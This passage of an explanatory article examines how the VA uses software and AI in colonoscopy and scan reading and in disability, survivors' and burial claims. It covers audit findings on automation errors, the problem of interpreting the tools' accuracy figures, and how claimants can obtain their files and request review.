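The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates this software as a medical device. To get clearance, the manufacturer usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A device with no similar predecessor needs a different review. In either case, the FDA's decision covers a stated use, such as pointing out possible polyps to a trained doctor, but not other uses, such as declaring a bowel free of cancer. The decision doesn't establish how well the device performs at a particular VA hospital,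 and it doesn't generally oblige the doctor to tell patients about the software.

Patients probably don't hear about the software unless the doctor mentions it. They are even less likely to hear about software that reads X-rays or CT scans, since many never meet the radiologist. Some of these programs only change the order in which the radiologist reads scans, for example by moving one with a suspected brain bleed to the top of the list. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a patient whose bleed the software misses may wait longer.

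The Pew survey found that people want to know about these tools more than about note-taking or scheduling software. Explaining colonoscopy software in the procedure room would achieve little because the patient is sedated. A sentence in the colonoscopy preparation instructions would reach patients while they can still ask questions or request that the doctor leave the software off. For scans, the VA could use the written report to name the software and confirm that a radiologist reviewed the images. Patients whose symptoms persist after a normal result could then ask whether the radiologist relied on the software and whether someone should read the scan again.

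## Explaining automation and AI in benefit claims

Veterans who claim disability compensation rarely meet the people who decide their claims, so they have less chance than patients to ask what software did. The VA can use software at nearly every step between the application and the decision letter. It calls some of this software AI and some automation, and has used both labels for one of its main tools.

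### Where software acts in a disability claim

A veteran files a claim listing the conditions that military service may have caused or made worse. The VA gathers service and medical records and often arranges an examination. A claims processor then decides whether each condition is connected to service and rates how disabling it is, from 0 to 100 percent. The VA sends the veteran a letter with the result.

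| Step | What software does | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Document intake | Sorts the conditions in the application | It puts a condition in the wrong category |
| Evidence gathering | Finds and summarizes records | It overlooks a record |
| Toxic exposure form | Fills in answers from the veteran's records | It leaves out an exposure |
| Fraud screening | Looks for suspicious patterns in medical questionnaires | It flags an honest claim |
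| Decision | Helps the employee draw up the rating decision | The employee relies on a faulty summary |
| Letter | Assembles the text | It omits something the law requires |

According to *Automating The Backlog* (2025), an algorithm sorts the claimed conditions at intake but does not decide the claim. A tool that does not decide claims can still delay them, as Santiago (2026) reports in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. The VA expected an earlier AI classifier for claims to save three to five days per decision. An employee on a fellowship analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the classifier slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated submissions. The VA withdrew the classifier in July 2021, conceding that it probably did not shorten waits, and removed the employee the same month. In September 2026 a federal appeals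 court revived his whistleblower case, though it has not ruled that the VA retaliated against him. Veterans whose claims took longer would have had no way to tell that a classifier was the reason.

Gathering evidence takes up most of the time needed to process a claim. In July 2026, 80% of VBA's 600,000 pending claims were at this stage, FedScoop reported. Automated Decision Support, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, searches the veteran's file and federal records and compiles a summary sheet for the claims processor. It now covers more than 170 of the VA's diagnostic codes, according to The War Horse, a news organization that covers the military. Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, told Congress that for a Navy veteran, the tool can check dates of service and whether the ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, then show the processor which requirements the claim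 meets (*AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, Government Executive, 2026).

In 2023, VA OIG reviewed high blood pressure cases handled by the first version of the tool and found errors in about 27% of them. The tool had missed relevant information, identified false evidence and failed to recognize duplicates. The VA replied that this was an early pilot at 16 sites, which had handled fewer than 8% of high blood pressure claims. It has since changed the system, and VA OIG accepted its progress in December 2025.

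Processors must still search the evidence themselves when they have the summary sheet, according to VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), but they may not have time to. Jason Anderson, who rated claims until May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool sped up his work but was "really hit or miss," and that he often had to find what it had missed. Staff must now spend 80% of their working hours on cases or risk a performance plan, according to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (2026). Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, fears that this pressure encourages staff to approve whatever the software presents. His worry is reasonable, but he doesn't work at the VA and isn't describing something he observed there.

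The VA has narrowed its plan to look for fraud in Disability Benefits Questionnaires. Officials said the review would not include past filings (Kime, 2026, *VA's review of disability claims for fraud won't include past filings*). The program uses Microsoft data analytics to find patterns that could indicate fraud.

Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in July 2026 that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation." That can be true even if AI contributes to the wording of a decision. At an April hearing, Rep. Maxine Dexter submitted a claim and said its explanation of a veteran's employability cited Google and quoted text that appeared to come from AI.

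Odd wording is poor evidence of AI, however. Paul Rushing, an Army veteran, received a denial that mentioned medical issues unrelated to his own. He suspected that someone had copied text from another veteran's letter, which doesn't require AI. Claimants usually can't tell from a strange letter whether a person or a program made the mistake.

### What 98.12% accuracy could mean

The VA reports that its tool for filling in toxic exposure forms has an accuracy rate of 98.12%, has been used on more than 181,000 forms and has saved 54,581 hours, or about 18 minutes per form. The VA estimates that filling in a form by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes, so employees apparently still do a good part of the work.

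The accuracy rate is harder to interpret because Military Times, which reported these figures from the inventory, does not specify whether it refers to whole forms or single answers. If 98.12% of the forms were entirely correct, about 3,400 contained an error. If the rate applies to each answer, the number could be far higher. For example, if the tool filled in ten answers per form, each with the same independent chance of being right, about 83% of forms (0.9812^10) would be entirely correct and more than 31,000 would contain an error. Ten is only an illustration, and real errors probably cluster in forms with poor records.

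The VA may also have measured accuracy on a test sample rather than on all 181,000 forms, in which case neither total is a count of actual mistakes. Processors are supposed to check the draft, so the totals also don't show how many errors reached a decision.

An exposure missing from the form could weaken a claim, since a doctor may rely on the form when judging whether an exposure caused the illness. A wrongly listed exposure may help the claim or make no difference. To make the figure useful, the VA would need to publish what it counted, what it compared the tool's answers with, how often the tool missed a real exposure, and how many errors employees corrected.

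The VA's accuracy rate across all disability claims depends heavily on whether it counts individual issues or whole claims. In spring 2026 it reported that it had decided more than 94% of issues correctly but only 83.31% of whole claims. The two figures are consistent, because if a claim has three issues and each has a 94% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.94^3, or about 83%. Sandra Flint, a VBA official, defended the switch to counting issues on the grounds that one mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong, which hides where the problem lies. That makes sense for managing staff, but a veteran with several conditions will care more about the whole-claim figure.

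It isn't clear whether software is making claims processing less accurate. Robles (2026) reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Rep. Nikki Budzinski had heard from VA employees whose claims technology produced incorrect information, and the employees Hogan interviewed in November described similar problems. The VA's own figures instead show the share of error-free claims rising from about 79% in 2024 to about 83%. But Lisa Van Haeren, who directs VA OIG's evaluations and audits office, told NOTUS that the VA checks its work against a limited list and that her auditors find more errors.

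Overtime, staff losses and production targets could also explain mistakes. The VA could separate these causes by comparing claims for the same condition, decided in the same months, with and without Automated Decision Support.

### Is Automated Decision Support AI?

Press secretary Quinn Slaven distinguished Automated Decision Support from "AI" in comments to Military Times, but that distinction is hard to reconcile with the inventory entry Nextgov/FCW quoted, which mentions machine learning. The inventory is better evidence because it describes this particular tool, while Slaven gave a general definition of automation. A purely rule-based tool also would not belong in the inventory.

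Slaven's statement could be true. VBA first piloted the tool in 2021, and GovCIO Media & Research's *VBA Uses Automation to Tackle Claims Surge, Augment Workforce* presents AI as a later addition. Checking whether a ship was within 12 nautical miles of a coast requires only a fixed rule, but finding the relevant dates and diagnoses in thousands of pages is better suited to machine learning. Telling veterans that the tool is not AI would still be misleading, even though calling all of it AI would probably be inaccurate.

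The label matters because OMB's safeguards apply only to AI, and the full set, including testing, monitoring and human review, only to high-impact AI.

| Software | How it works | Do OMB's AI rules cover it? | Its part in a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic exposure form tool | Machine learning | Yes, as high-impact AI | Fills in part of a form |
| Automated Decision Support | Machine learning, probably with fixed rules | Yes, with full safeguards only if the VA classes it as high-impact | Finds and summarizes evidence |
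| Survivors' compensation system | Fixed rules | No | Can grant a claim with no employee involved |
| Burial benefits system | Fixed rules | No | Can pay or refuse expenses |

The AI rules leave out the two systems that can decide a claim. One reason to treat fixed rules differently from AI is that an auditor can read them and they give the same result every time. But a widow whose payment is wrong needs to know that no person looked at her claim, whichever method the software used. The VA could avoid the argument over labels by telling claimants whether the software found documents, filled in a form or made the decision.

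### Survivors' claims that software granted

VA OIG's review of April 30, 2026 examined rule-based automation, not machine learning or generative AI. It covered claims for monthly compensation for survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. VA OIG drew a random sample of 160 claims from an estimated 8,100 that the automated system granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Half the sampled claims involved high blood pressure as a cause of death, because early tests had suggested more errors in those claims. VA OIG weighted the results to account for this.

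The evidence supported most of the grants, but none of the 160 decisions listed it properly, and most mentioned only the death certificate. The letters for 145 of them left out favorable findings, such as that the veteran's service qualified. Those findings bind the VA in later decisions unless there was a clear error, so a survivor may need them years afterward. VA OIG estimated that at least 8,000 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

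Nine claims in the sample led to wrong payments. From these, VA OIG cautiously estimated that at least 2% of all the grants, or about 190, were paid incorrectly, with errors totaling at least $2.7 million. The central estimates were 418 claims and $6.7 million, with wide margins of error because they were based on only nine cases. News reports described the $2.7 million as overpayments, but it also includes underpayments.

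In one case, a veteran who had received benefits for hypertension died in 2023. The death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition in which pressure is high in the arteries of the lungs. The system approved the family's claim two days after they applied, leading to $22,692 in improper payments, according to *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026). Linking the two conditions would have required a doctor's opinion. The system may have treated the shared word "hypertension" as a match, a mistake that a trained processor might have caught.

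WHQR's headline, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, is overstated. A letter with an incomplete list of evidence is a legal problem, but it doesn't mean the survivor received the wrong amount. The audit also can't show how often software wrongly denied survivors' compensation, because it examined only granted claims, and the system leaves other claims to an employee.

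An analyst reported the problem with the evidence lists in April 2020, and the VA closed the report that month without fixing it. VA OIG found similar errors in 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. The staff who checked automated decisions used a shorter checklist than the one for manual claims, and the shorter checklist did not cover everything the law requires in a letter.

VBA agreed that changes were needed but said its automated decisions "comply with all legal requirements." It planned to move to a new platform in April 2026 and then improve the explanations, evidence dates and favorable findings.

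| VA OIG's recommendation | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make automated decisions and letters comply with the law and VA procedures | Open; VBA's target was October 31, 2026 |
| Revise the checklist so automated decisions get the same scrutiny as manual ones | Closed July 8, 2026 |
| Consult VA lawyers on whether the plan sent to Congress complied with the PACT Act | Closed July 8, 2026 |

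The third recommendation did not require the VA to put a person back into these decisions. VA lawyers had advised in 2022 that the PACT Act's principle against end-to-end automation was aspirational and did not prevent automatic payment of certain survivors' benefits. VBA also told VA OIG that software had processed and granted some survivors' claims from start to finish since 2014.

### Burial claims and an outdated rule

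An earlier VA OIG review, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), examined another rule-based system, which handles burial benefits. VA OIG estimated that 10,300 of 12,500 claims, or 83%, contained an error. The 12,500 included only automated claims from eligible people with a funeral bill on file, completed between January 2023 and March 2024. Errors may have been less common in other automated burial claims.

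Most of the errors involved the cost of transporting the veteran's remains. The system handled 90% of burial allowances and 95% of plot allowances correctly, but it got transportation wrong in 79% of claims. In about 4,000 cases, it denied the expense when it should have passed the claim to an employee. VBA later corrected and paid those claims. In another 4,700, the letter included no decision on transportation, so the family could not tell that the VA had left part of the claim undecided. About 2,000 claims were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million, or roughly $950 each.

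The software followed its instructions. A law that took effect on January 5, 2023, made more families eligible for transportation payments, but the VA did not update the rules until August. One outdated rule could therefore affect thousands of families.

VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimated that employees also made errors, in about 34% of 27,100 cases involving proposed or final benefit reductions. That rate can't be compared directly with the 83% because cutting a disability payment is a different task from paying for a funeral, and the two reviews selected cases and counted errors differently.

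### AI that suggests a decision

The VA expects AI to do more than gather evidence. On July 13, 2026, Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, testified to a House subcommittee that the VA had described generative AI as capable of automating document intake, classification and "preliminary adjudication," meaning a first decision on a claim. He called this an opportunity but warned that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their output, which makes errors and misuse harder to detect.

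Thomas also warned that it can be hard to tell who is accountable for a decision made with generative AI, which could complicate an appeal for both the veteran and the claims processor. Suppose AI proposes a 30% rating and the processor accepts it, but the records support 50%. The veteran can still win by pointing to the records, without knowing about the AI. But an appeal corrects only one claim. If the AI regularly misses handwritten notes, someone at the VA has to notice the pattern across many claims and take responsibility for fixing it.

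GAO considers it vital to keep a "human in the loop" who reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. To find out whether that person has any influence, the VA would have to keep each AI suggestion alongside the final decision and count how often processors changed the suggestion. A very low rate of changes could mean that the suggestions were excellent or that processors approved them too quickly, so auditors would also need to check a sample of decisions against the evidence.

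The 2025 inventory lists 28 uses for processing government benefits, most of which were in pre-deployment. One of these, Smart Ratings Recommendation, would have proposed a rating for an employee to approve, but VA spokesman Pete Kasperowicz told The War Horse that the VA had paused it indefinitely. Another planned tool, AICES, would search health and service records so that the VA could decide some claims without an in-person examination.

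Veterans would have good reason to want to be told about a tool like AICES. Many would be glad to avoid another appointment, but those whose records are thin or out of date might prefer to see an examiner. Rep. Jack Bergman said in April that since August 2025 the VA had been piloting a program that fills in disability questionnaires from medical records. The VA's website lists a similar program as still in pre-deployment.

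### What a decision letter must explain

Federal law requires a notice of decision to give the claimant:

- the issues the VA decided
- a summary of the evidence it considered and of the laws and regulations that apply
- any findings in the claimant's favor
- for a denial, the requirements the claim did not meet
- how to obtain or see the evidence
- where relevant, what the claimant would need to show for service connection or a higher rating
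- how to seek a review

The list does not include software, so the VA can lawfully send a letter without mentioning Automated Decision Support or even telling a survivor that no employee took part. The letter must still summarize the evidence, whether a person or a program found it, but the automated survivors' letters often lacked this summary.

The VA could add a sentence to its decision letters explaining how software was used, without a new law. For most disability claims, it might say, "Software searched your records and prepared a summary; a VA employee made this decision." For a survivor's claim that was fully automated, it could say, "Software decided this claim using fixed rules, and no employee reviewed it." Software already generates these letters from standard text, so the VA would only have to add the sentence once to each template.

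The sentence would lengthen decision letters that are already long, and some people might blame software for a denial that had nothing to do with it. The VA would also need a reliable record of which tools it used on each claim. But the sentence would give claimants a practical reason to compare the evidence list with what they sent. Without it, they may assume that a person has read every page.

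### Getting the file and asking for a review

Claimants need to find the error, but they don't need to prove that software caused it. The best place to look is the claims file, which they can request under the Privacy Act with VA Form 20-10206. An accredited representative, such as one from a veterans' organization, may be able to see the electronic file sooner.

It helps to ask specifically for the rating decision and its code sheet, the examination reports, any toxic exposure memo and any automated summary of the evidence. The claimant can then check whether the VA had each important record and whether the decision mentions it. The places and dates of service in the toxic exposure memo are especially worth checking.

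The right type of review depends on what went wrong.

| Option | New evidence | Often suits |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental claim | Required, and it must be relevant | A record that the VA never had |
| Higher-level review by a senior employee | Not allowed | A record that the VA had but overlooked |
| Appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals | Depends on the type of appeal | A dispute that needs a judge |

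Claimants generally have one year from the date on the letter to request a higher-level review or appeal to the Board. They can file a supplemental claim later, but filing within the year usually protects the earlier start date for payments. Anyone who receives the letter late in that year should not wait for the whole file before acting.

A request for review should name the overlooked document, its date and the relevant page, though this won't guarantee a careful reading. Rushing sent the VA a supplemental note from one of its own physicians, and the VA denied the claim again within days. According to documents NOTUS reviewed, the VA employee had not assessed the new evidence. Higher-level reviews may also take time because the number pending has doubled since January 2025.

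Claire Hillan Sosa, a disability lawyer, also told WHQR that if the VA denied survivors' compensation in a letter that lacked a legally required element, the decision may not be final and the original claim may still be pending. That could protect an early start date for benefits. Her advice concerns denials, but the defective letters in VA OIG's sample all granted benefits, so a survivor should ask an accredited representative or lawyer to read the letter.

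People the system paid by mistake need to watch for a notice proposing to end the benefit, because they may have only a limited time to request a hearing. Hillan Sosa thought the VA was unlikely to demand repayment when the mistake was its own, but she did not rule it out.
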